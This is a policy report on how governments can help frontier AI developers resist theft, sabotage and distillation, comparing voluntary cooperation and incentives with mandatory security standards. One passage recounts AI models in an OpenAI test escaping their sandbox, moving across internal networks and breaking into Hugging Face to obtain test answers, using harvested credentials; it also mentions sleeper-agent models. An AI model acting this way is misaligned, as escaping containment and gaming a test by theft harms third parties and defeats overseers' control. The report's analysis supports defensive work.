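# How governments should help AI companies defend themselves against cyber threats: incentives or mandatory standards

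## What AI companies have to protect and how governments can help

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the most capable level, the best-known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies hold things that foreign intelligence services, criminals and commercial rivals would like to copy or damage. A successful attack may also harm people far outside the company, for instance if a hostile state runs a stolen model that is good at breaking into computer networks. Governments therefore take an interest, but they disagree about how far to go. Some officials and researchers want the state to share what its intelligence services know and reward companies that protect themselves well. Others want to write a minimum standard of security into law, or put government observers inside the companies. Most of the debate concerns the United States, where all three developers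 have their headquarters.

### What attackers want

The most valuable single asset is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), the US research organization, cites reported training costs for two 2023 models: $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but neither is much of an obstacle. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) and thought that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. The developer cannot filter, monitor or recall a stolen copy. However, a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so defenders can notice or block an unauthorized copy more easily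 than the theft of a document.

Research secrets are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make one company's models better than another's. Each insight is spread across source code, chat messages, experiment logs and the memories of staff, and a few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to give it away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal one. Their main remedy is compartmentalization, which limits how many people and systems hold the whole of an idea. They think protection against the most capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication, all of which would change how a research laboratory works.

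Sabotage of training data is a bigger concern than theft, because developers often scrape the data from public sources or buy them from suppliers who also sell to others. An attacker who can alter the data may be able to alter how the model behaves. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* points to experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that looked harmless in testing and behaved maliciously later. The article focuses more on the unreleased models on developers' internal systems, both those still in testing and specialized ones that speed up AI research. An intruder in those systems can also collect passwords and read staff messages, and use both to gain further access.

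The last asset is the model's outputs, which the companies sell. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, known as distillation, can copy some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. It is also an ordinary research technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A rival who wants to distill someone else's model needs accounts and has to ask the model a great many questions. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because a developer has to send outputs to its paying customers.

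### Attackers and RAND's five security levels

Attackers range from amateurs to the intelligence services of large states, and not all of their methods are digital. RAND lists 38 ways to gain access to model weights, including guessing passwords, exploiting outdated software, bribery, extortion, planting a spy among job applicants and armed break-in. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. But some states have budgets that no company can match. RAND cites allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, and a 2023 statement by the FBI's director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

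RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker. A system at a given level can probably stop most attacks from that class. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also taken all the measures in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One safeguard at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication: a password alone does not open an account |
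| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | The weights stay on servers, never on laptops or other local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits how fast data can flow out of the system that stores the weights |
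| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | The weights sit on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers |

Two of the steps on this scale matter more than the rest for government policy. One is the step from SL2 to SL3, which adds protection against insiders. A company can follow industry best practice, reach SL2, and still have no defense against an employee who decides to steal from it. The other is the step to SL5. RAND wrote in mid-2024 that no developer could reach it yet, that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. If that is right, even a company with unlimited money and goodwill needs the government's help to get there.

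RAND offered the scale as a tool for calibration, not as a legal standard. It is based on a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, who agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A rule that refers to SL4 or SL5 would therefore rely on the part of the scale where the experts disagreed most.

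### What has happened so far

As of early December 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a closed frontier model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private. But RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently, and cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks seem to have come from someone the developer had given access to, not from a break-in.

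The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The publicly known incidents involve the other assets.

The best-documented case involves an insider. In March 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, announced charges against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer accused of taking confidential files while secretly working for two companies based in China. Prosecutors said he took more than 2,000 pages, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). The files dealt with AI chips and supercomputing, not model weights.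 In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage for the benefit of the Chinese government, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported.

In August the judge overturned half of that verdict, acquitting Ding of espionage but letting the theft convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which the judge considered insufficient proof that Ding had intentionally colluded with Beijing. Miller (2026) reported in September, in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.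 Ding is appealing, and the State Department has meanwhile sanctioned the engineer's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Accounts written before August 2026 often present the case as proven Chinese espionage, which is no longer accurate. The case still shows that one employee, without much skill or organization, could take a large volume of secrets from one of the world's richest technology companies.

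Much less is known about an intrusion at OpenAI in 2023. The Cipher Brief's article reports in one sentence that someone compromised the company's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. It does not say who did it or how. If the account is accurate, the case fits what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say about research secrets, which are as likely to be in chat threads as in secure storage.

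The third case concerns distillation rather than a break-in. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the six companies got around bans on Chinese users through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. By spreading their requests over many routes, they kept any single American company from seeing the whole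 campaign.

The advisory is an official accusation by three agencies with access to secret intelligence, which makes it credible, but it is not a court's finding. The agencies state the extraction as fact but say only that the Chinese government "likely" knew of it. They allege breaches of the American companies' terms of use, which is not the same as alleging criminal theft. The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. This error does not invalidate the general charge, but it is a reason for caution about the finer claims, such as which American model was distilled into which Chinese one.

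The fourth case began on 16 July 2026 with *Security incident disclosure* (2026) from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing AI models and datasets. An autonomous AI agent had uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how the site processes data, and used it to run code on one of the company's machines. Over a weekend, the agent collected several credentials, spread through multiple internal clusters and reached some internal datasets, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with the public models. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was.

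Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own. The company had been testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could exploit software flaws, and had weakened their tendency to refuse such work for the test. The models ran in a sealed-off environment whose only opening was an internal server for installing software packages. They found a flaw in that server that its maker hadn't known about, used it to break out, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. Fortune (2026) reported that a second company, Modal Labs, said the agent had gained access there too. OpenAI acknowledged that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

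Both companies agree on the main facts, which makes this the firmest of the four cases. Nobody stole anything from OpenAI, but the incident bears on its defenses because the models crossed the company's research network through a flaw that a human intruder could also have used. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from Z.AI, one of the six Chinese companies that the American agencies would accuse two months later.

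### What a government can do

Governments can help in four ways. They can share what they know about attackers and their methods (threat intelligence), along with the practices they use to protect their own secrets. They can reward companies for good security, for example with contracts or protection from lawsuits. They can require a minimum level of security by law, with checks and penalties. And they can have officials observe a company's systems, staff or security directly instead of relying on the company's reports.

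In the United States, this work falls mainly to four government bodies. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks. It runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry that began in 2021 and has held exercises on AI-related attacks. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, so it is the most likely to notice a foreign service preparing an operation. The FBI investigates espionage and computer crime inside the country. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, tests AI models and develops voluntary standards for them. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, has proposed that the NSA and CAISI lead the work on how companies could reach the highest levels of security, and warns that even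 developing that option could take years. CSET also notes that some intelligence would reveal its source if shared, but suggests that agencies can still pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities.

None of the four is a regulator of AI companies' security. Their present role is to advise, warn, test and investigate.

The cases call for different tools. Information sharing suits distillation best because a campaign spread over many providers becomes visible only when they compare records, as the September advisory recommends. The government could help companies guard against insiders by vetting job applicants, since it can investigate their backgrounds in ways an employer cannot. The Hugging Face incident is harder to match to a tool. No agency could have warned OpenAI about a flaw the software's maker did not yet know about. A legal rule requiring tests to take place in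 an isolated environment might not have helped either, unless it also required proof that the isolation worked, because OpenAI described its environment as "highly isolated" and the models still got out.

### RAND's comparison of four approaches

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, is the most systematic attempt to compare the options. It describes four arrangements. In the first, Congress passes a law requiring every developer of high-risk models to meet security standards, and a new body in the Department of Commerce enforces them. In the second, the government buys AI only from developers it has authorized, so the rules bind only companies that want federal business. In the third, an industry consortium certifies its members after outside audits and can withdraw the certificate. In the fourth, companies regulate themselves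 without a compliance regime, and the government helps where they want it to, with standards, intelligence, staff vetting and trial attacks on their systems.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in keeping industry's burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
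| Self-regulation with public-private collaboration | Low | Low | High |

The last column is easy to misread: "Low" there means a heavy burden.

These ratings are Mitch and colleagues' judgments, since the three compliance regimes exist only on paper and could not be measured. They drew on seven existing US security regimes in other industries, interviews with experts and published research, and gave a short reason for each rating. The "High" for security under government enforcement assumes that the law works as intended and has a competent agency behind it. Mitch and colleagues themselves found that regimes with a weak element, such as poor verification, leave more gaps. In their table, they also credit this option with defending against nation-states, but in the text they say only that it has the "greatest potential" to do so. RAND's own finding a year earlier, that SL5 was out of everyone's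 reach, supports the more cautious wording.

The first two columns also overlap. Authorization for federal use loses marks for security because companies can opt out, and for compliance because only government contractors take part, which are nearly the same point. Counting that point once makes the trade-off simpler. The more companies an approach binds, and the more tightly it binds them, the more security it should provide and the more it costs them.

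Mitch and colleagues leave the choice open, saying it depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become and whether market incentives are enough to make companies protect themselves. Someone who thinks frontier models could eventually cause a catastrophe has reason to favor strict, government-led standards, while a milder view of the risk supports certification or voluntary partnership.

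## The case for voluntary cooperation and rewards

The lightest approach in RAND's comparison leaves AI companies in charge of their own security, while the government helps those that want help. Its supporters usually add rewards for companies that protect themselves well. This is broadly the Trump administration's position in the United States. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, the president promised to work with the private sector and rejected "overly burdensome regulation". Some developers want similar help. Mitch and colleagues note that in March 2025 Anthropic asked the government for faster security clearances and systematic collaboration with the intelligence agencies. It also asked for technical security standards, so a company can favor cooperation and still want the government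 to define good security.

The argument starts with a developer's own engineers, who know where copies of the model weights are stored, which researchers need them and which safeguards would halt an experiment. Officials would have to learn all this from the companies, and Mitch and colleagues warn that the government may lack the expertise to write AI security requirements and keep them up to date. They also warn that companies may treat an imposed rule as a checklist and do the minimum. A company that chooses its own measures can spend its money on those that stop the most attacks, which are not always the most elaborate.

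Threats also change faster than rules. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security standards and guidance. Several measures, including the monitoring of interactions with model weights, had no detailed standard, so a legislature that wanted to require them today would have little established practice to refer to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that houses CAISI, is trying to produce early drafts faster, but haste could lock in an approach before anyone knows which works best. These problems count against rules that require specific measures, but they count less against a rule that requires only a result, such as keeping state hackers away from the weights, and lets the company choose the method.

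A company that finds an intruder and tells others can face lawsuits, bad publicity and questions from regulators, while most of the benefit goes to other companies that can now look for the same attacker. If a report can also lead to a fine, the company's lawyers have good reason to keep it short. The loss of information is greatest for near misses and half-understood anomalies, because outsiders would probably never hear of them otherwise. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda for the field, argue that developers will keep sharing information only if they trust that doing so will not expose them to disproportionate legal, reputational or competitive risk.

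Finally, a company that is legally required to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service still won't know what that service is planning, but the government may. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They estimate that SL5 would take at least five years and require the government's help, which RAND also thought necessary. The case for cooperation is therefore strongest at SL5. It is weaker at SL3, because a company needs money and determination to get there but not secret intelligence, and a legal requirement could supply the determination.

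### How a warning reaches a company and comes back

Mitch and colleagues use a hypothetical example to trace how a warning could reach AI companies. An intelligence agency learns that a foreign group is emailing the companies' staff to trick them into giving up their passwords. The agency cannot simply forward its report, because the report might reveal how it found out.

The agency first writes a "tearline", a version of the report that leaves out the source but keeps the details defenders can use, such as the internet addresses behind the emails. It sends the tearline to one lead federal agency, which passes it to the companies' security teams. Each team searches its records for those details, known as indicators of compromise, and reports back to the lead agency, even if it finds nothing. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and sends the result to the intelligence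 agencies. It also gives more detail to the companies that found traces of the attack.

Companies' reports back to the intelligence agency make this exchange more than a warning service, because the agency can see the attackers but not the companies' networks, and each company can see only its own. Even a reply of "nothing found" helps show whether the attackers are targeting the whole industry or a few companies.

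However, any handover of information can fail. Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that they had to deal with too many agencies. One industry expert said the government concentrates on technical data that companies can often get themselves, and gives executives too little analysis of which states are targeting them and how seriously. Executives could use that analysis to decide how much to spend on security. Sending more information of every kind would not help, because a security team with more warnings than it can read may miss an important one.

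Alternatively, governments can give selected employees security clearances so they can read the original report. These employees learn more this way, but they need access to a secure room and cannot pass the details to uncleared colleagues, who may be the ones running the defenses. Google already handles classified data, but newer companies may not have the facilities to do so.

Mitch and colleagues recommend a single lead agency for AI companies and suggest that CISA or the NSA may be better suited to intelligence work than CAISI. The government has not chosen one. Treasury runs the newest information-sharing body. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, Geller (2026) reported in November that the administration had left CISA out of its new AI task force. Experts told Geller that the omission could hamper the task force's work with operators of critical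 infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

### What the 2015 sharing law protects

A company that shares information about an attack takes a legal risk. A customer might sue over private data in the files, a competition authority might object to rivals sharing information, and a journalist might obtain the report through a public records request. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove these risks.

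The law protects companies in three main ways. Courts must dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving threat information if it followed the law's rules. Competitors may exchange such information without breaking antitrust law, although price-fixing and dividing up a market remain illegal. Information that a company gives the government is exempt from federal and state public records laws and keeps its status as a trade secret. Regulators may not use it to take action against the company's lawful activities, but they may use it when writing new cybersecurity rules.

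These protections apply only if the information describes a threat or a defense against one and the company shares it for a cybersecurity purpose. The company must first remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. To be protected from lawsuits over sharing with the federal government, it generally has to use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. A company that sent the information only to CAISI, in the Department of Commerce, could not count on that protection. The law also keeps sharing voluntary by barring the government from demanding the information or making a contract depend on it.

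The law covers the act of sharing, not the breach itself. If careless security let the attacker in, customers can still sue over that.

The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act also fits some AI threats badly, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. This affects distillation because the September 2026 advisory accuses the six Chinese companies of breaching terms of use. Using proxies and shared accounts may be more than a breach of terms, and terms for business customers may not count as consumer terms, but a cautious lawyer could still hesitate to let a developer send its account records to a rival. Mitch and colleagues want Congress to state that the law covers AI companies and vulnerabilities specific to AI. Congress has so far only extended the law for short periods, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think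 tank, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) described it as close to expiring again in mid-November.

### The channels for sharing

The US government has published an information-sharing guide for AI companies, planned a dedicated center and opened a clearinghouse for software flaws. Only the guide and the center are mainly about attacks on AI systems.

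The *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA (2025) released in January 2025, explains how members of CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities that involve AI systems. CISA analyzes the reports, removes identifying details and passes unclassified findings to other members. Mitch and colleagues suggest extending the playbook to explicitly name indicators of compromise, the details a company needs to check whether the same attacker has reached its network.

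The plan for voluntary cooperation centers on the AI-ISAC. An ISAC (information sharing and analysis center) is a body through which organizations exchange threat intelligence, usually within one industry such as banking or energy. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI and assigned the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office to set it up. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn others.

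Progress on the AI information-sharing center has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was still circulating among agencies and that the center had no launch date. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel the need to set up a parallel group. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quoted him describing the state of the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue". The government does not appear to have announced a launch since then.

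The delay may matter less if existing bodies can do the work. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's information-sharing center, argued that they can in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the Action Plan. Mitch and colleagues also mention a special group for frontier developers inside the IT-ISAC, which would avoid the cost of building a new institution. They would support a separate center only if the companies showed they wanted one, because agencies have previously set up sharing platforms that few companies used.

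The Gold Eagle clearinghouse opened in July 2026 under Executive Order 14409. It brings together AI developers and providers of essential services to share software vulnerabilities that advanced AI has found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that the Treasury would manage it with help from CISA, the Defense Department and industry. The group uses frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws, and decides which ones need fixing first.

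Gold Eagle mainly protects the hospitals, banks and utilities that run the flawed software. AI companies take part more as suppliers of the tools than as beneficiaries, though they still gain something because they use the same software as everyone else. The models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July used the sort of flaw the clearinghouse exists to find. But it was not set up to warn a developer that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of its engineers, or that someone is copying its model through thousands of accounts.

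### Testing and vetting as services

The government can also lend AI companies its red teams, which attack an organization's systems with permission to find weak points. Many AI companies already employ or hire such teams, but Mitch and colleagues think government ones could add to this work because some use classified intelligence to imitate the methods of Chinese or Russian hackers, and because they can spend longer on a test. Commercial tests typically last two to three months, while CISA once spent eight months testing a single federal agency.

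CISA and the NSA already offer such tests free to some private organizations, mainly defense contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. AI is not its own critical infrastructure sector. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) reported in August on a proposal that would make it one, name CISA as the lead agency, and give AI companies access to a range of federal services.

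Government red teams are short of staff, and CISA's shrank in early 2025, which limits their availability. Companies may also hesitate to show their weaknesses to officials who could later regulate them. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the attackers and the company's defenders work together openly. These exercises build trust and teach the defenders what to look for, but they cannot test whether the defenders would notice a real intruder without warning.

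Mitch and colleagues describe several ways the government could help AI companies vet staff for insider threats. It could grant full security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs and then keep checking them against criminal, financial and terrorism databases. Only US citizens qualify for a clearance, so this would exclude many of the field's leading researchers. A lighter background investigation could cover foreign nationals and leave the hiring decision to the company, but it would need new legal authority. The lightest option is a name check, in which a company could submit names and receive a pass or fail for each.

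Chemical plants once had to screen staff against the government's terrorism watchlist, and the program found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Such screening can find people already on a list, but it would probably not have revealed the Google engineer Linwei Ding's secret work for companies in China. Vetting can also produce false matches that deprive innocent people of jobs, and the agency that handles clearances already has a large backlog. If the government offers vetting as an optional service, each company can decide which positions justify the delay.

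### How rewards change a company's sums

Governments can give companies more reason to invest in security by lowering its cost through help or raising its return through rewards. A company that considers only its own interests will adopt a safeguard if the losses it expects to avoid, plus any reward, exceed the cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and saves the company an expected $30 million a year in losses. The company has no financial reason to adopt it unless it receives more than $20 million a year in help or rewards. Federal contracts, certificates, legal protection, subsidies and land can all fill that gap, but they differ in who pays and which companies respond.

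**Federal contracts.** In RAND's second option, agencies would buy AI only from developers that the government has authorized. At the time of the report, developers could sell models to agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to the systems they use to build those models. Authorization would require them to apply those controls. The government would rate how sensitive the intended use is, an accredited outside assessor would test the developer's security, and the developer would submit a security plan. The authorization might last two years, and the government could suspend or revoke it.

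The required level would rise with the sensitivity of the data:

| Data the model would handle | Security required |
|---|---|
| Personal or financial data, such as staff records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Law enforcement or critical infrastructure data | SL4 |
| Secret and Top Secret data | SL5 |

RAND found in 2024 that no developer could reach SL5, so a strict reading of the last row would leave the government with no authorized supplier for its most sensitive work. Yet according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Defense Department announced agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. The agreements suggest that federal business attracts developers, but they also show how much the government wants the models. Refusing a supplier over weak security becomes harder as the government's need for that supplier grows.

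RAND's third option is industry certification, which relies on reputation. Members of the industry consortium would write the audit standard together and appear in a public register, and the consortium would publish its reasons for withdrawing a certificate. Certification lets customers tell careful companies from careless ones, so that security can win business. It also reassures each company that rivals that have joined are bearing similar costs. Mitch and colleagues think companies may follow rules more willingly if they helped write them.

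The weakness of voluntary certification is that nobody has to join, and members have an interest in keeping the standard easy. Mitch and colleagues point out that the industry-run schemes they studied for electricity and payment cards both relied on powers the government had authorized. The AI industry has nothing similar. Certification would therefore work best if large customers, insurers or the government refused to deal with uncertified companies, but that would make it less voluntary.

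**Liability protection.** A government could make companies that meet a recognized security standard harder to sue after a breach. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 does this for ordinary businesses. If a company's security program follows a recognized framework, the company can use that as a defense against claims that poor security caused a data breach. Gekker and colleagues mention similar "safe harbor" rules as one way to encourage AI companies to invest. Unlike the 2015 sharing law, which covers only the exchange of information, this protection would cover the breach itself.

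The value of legal protection for companies that meet a security standard depends on how much they expect to lose in lawsuits. If the company in the example expects lawsuits over breaches to cost it an average of $25 million a year, and meeting the standard would remove that risk, the protection is enough to fill the $20 million gap. But it is unclear who could successfully sue a developer if a foreign state stole a model and used it to attack someone else. If nobody could, the protection would give developers little extra reason to guard against the most serious kind of theft. Victims of a breach may also lose their claim against a company that met the standard only on paper.

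**Subsidies.** Gekker and colleagues favor public money for protections that mainly benefit the country rather than the company. They suggest direct funding, tax incentives or shared infrastructure. A subsidy is the most direct way to fill the gap and could pay for measures that no company would buy alone. But the government risks paying for security that a company would have bought anyway. In the example, a government that couldn't see the company's accounts might pay the full $50 million when $20 million would have been enough.

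**Land and power.** Data centers need sites, permits and a lot of electricity, so faster access to them could be worth more to a developer than cash. President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 offered federal land for AI data centers and required tenants to follow standards for cyber and physical security, including for model weights. President Trump revoked it six months later and has since sought to speed up permits for data centers more generally. Gekker and colleagues propose that developers work with the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already guard nuclear materials and have secure sites and the people to run them. Access to these sites would then provide some of the security as well as reward the developer. This kind of reward would mostly help companies that are about to build, and the government would lose much of its leverage once the data center was running.

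### What federal policy asks of companies

So far the federal government has asked little of AI companies on security and required almost nothing. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 mainly gave tasks to agencies. Besides the AI-ISAC, it proposed that agencies collect more intelligence on AI-related risks and share more threat information with developers.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a new model has advanced hacking abilities. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order's section on this framework cannot be used to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. The order sets no standard for how developers must protect their weights. The section's references to cybersecurity and insider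 risk describe the conditions under which the government may have access to a model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps in the voluntary framework. Major developers might decline to take part, and the order provided no new money. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could also become targets. The report also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies that know this may doubt that the framework will be voluntary in practice, and the argument for cooperation depends on their trusting that it will be.

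National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed three days after the order, is more relevant to the companies' own defenses. It directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include shared information, joint testing and technical support. The memorandum is the closest the administration has come to the kind of help RAND considers necessary for SL5, although participation is voluntary for companies, as it is under the order.

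The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. It is the first of these documents to come with deadlines for the companies. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

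This resembles RAND's industry certification, with the White House in place of the consortium. However, it may do little to prevent theft or sabotage unless the January standards cover them. The timing is also awkward, since companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know what the auditors will check.

### How experts ranked sharing and partnerships

Gekker and colleagues asked experts which projects would do most for AI security. The experts ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They ranked partnerships between government and companies sixth. Both results support the case for cooperation, but the survey was small.

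The researchers began with five interviews, having invited 30 people, and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop with 14 experts, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, who added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. The researchers also counted the existing efforts in each area, and calculated cost-effectiveness as follows:

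cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before averaging the importance ratings, they converted the five-point scale to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. A rating of 5 therefore counted ten times as much as a 4. These are the scores for the projects closest to this debate:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Share government intelligence on threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
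| Form partnerships for large security investments | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| Build organizations for sharing, such as an AI-ISAC | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Develop ways to audit AI companies' security | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Develop protocols for sharing incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |
| Write technical security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 |
| Provide government background checks for sensitive staff | 24.20 | 0.48 |

Information sharing also appears sixth in the published ranking for cost-effectiveness, but Gekker and colleagues merged three of the projects in the table into that entry. It ranks high for importance because of intelligence sharing, while its cost-effectiveness rank comes from the much more modest job of writing protocols for incidents. An AI-ISAC on its own scored only 0.08, perhaps partly because the formula gives lower scores to work that others are already doing.

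Small differences in importance mean little because only 14 people voted. A single expert who changed a 4 to a 5 would add more than six points to a project's average, enough to lift partnerships from sixth place to fourth. The authors disclose that several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from some of the recommendations, including partnerships and audits. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with this in mind.

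The experts rated projects, not whether governments should make them voluntary or compulsory. Audits scored almost as high as an AI-ISAC for importance and far higher for cost-effectiveness, and a government could offer audits as a service or require them by law. Gekker and colleagues also treat partnership as compatible with regulation, writing that it could let governments encourage companies to adopt costly protections and, "where necessary, mandate" them.

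## The case for mandatory minimum security standards

Supporters of mandatory minimum standards, which companies would have to meet by law, do not object to shared intelligence or free red teams. They worry that a developer can accept all of that help and still decide that protecting its weights against insiders would slow its research too much, and that nobody can overrule that decision under a voluntary system.

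Supporters of mandatory standards argue first that if a hostile state uses a stolen model to attack hospitals and power companies, they may lose far more than the developer did. Mitch and colleagues compare this to the chemical industry. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and they have no say in how much its owner spends on security. AI developers don't count other people's losses when they set their own security budgets, so a government that relied on incentives would have to pay them to do so. A legal requirement puts the cost of security on the company that creates the risk.

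The strength of this argument depends on a forecast of harm. Mitch and colleagues concede that AI, unlike nuclear power, has few examples of a company's security failure seriously harming society. But Congress has acted on such forecasts before, as with the security rules for chemical plants, which aimed to prevent an attack rather than respond to one.

Supporters also doubt that companies will keep their promises. Several developers have published frameworks promising stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. These promises are not legally binding, and a company can rewrite its own framework. The frameworks also differ in how they measure a model's abilities, when they call for more security and which safeguards they require. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees who described leading developers as lax about security because they did not want to slow down.

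Those accounts come from people who had left, but the incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, states that some of the world's largest technology companies skipped basic precautions when they tested frontier models on internet-connected systems. The companies noticed most of the resulting break-ins long afterwards because they had monitored the tests poorly. They had failed to contain their own models, but keeping intruders out also requires isolated systems and someone watching them. The precautions they skipped were long-established good practice that no company needed secret intelligence to adopt, so a legal minimum could have covered them.

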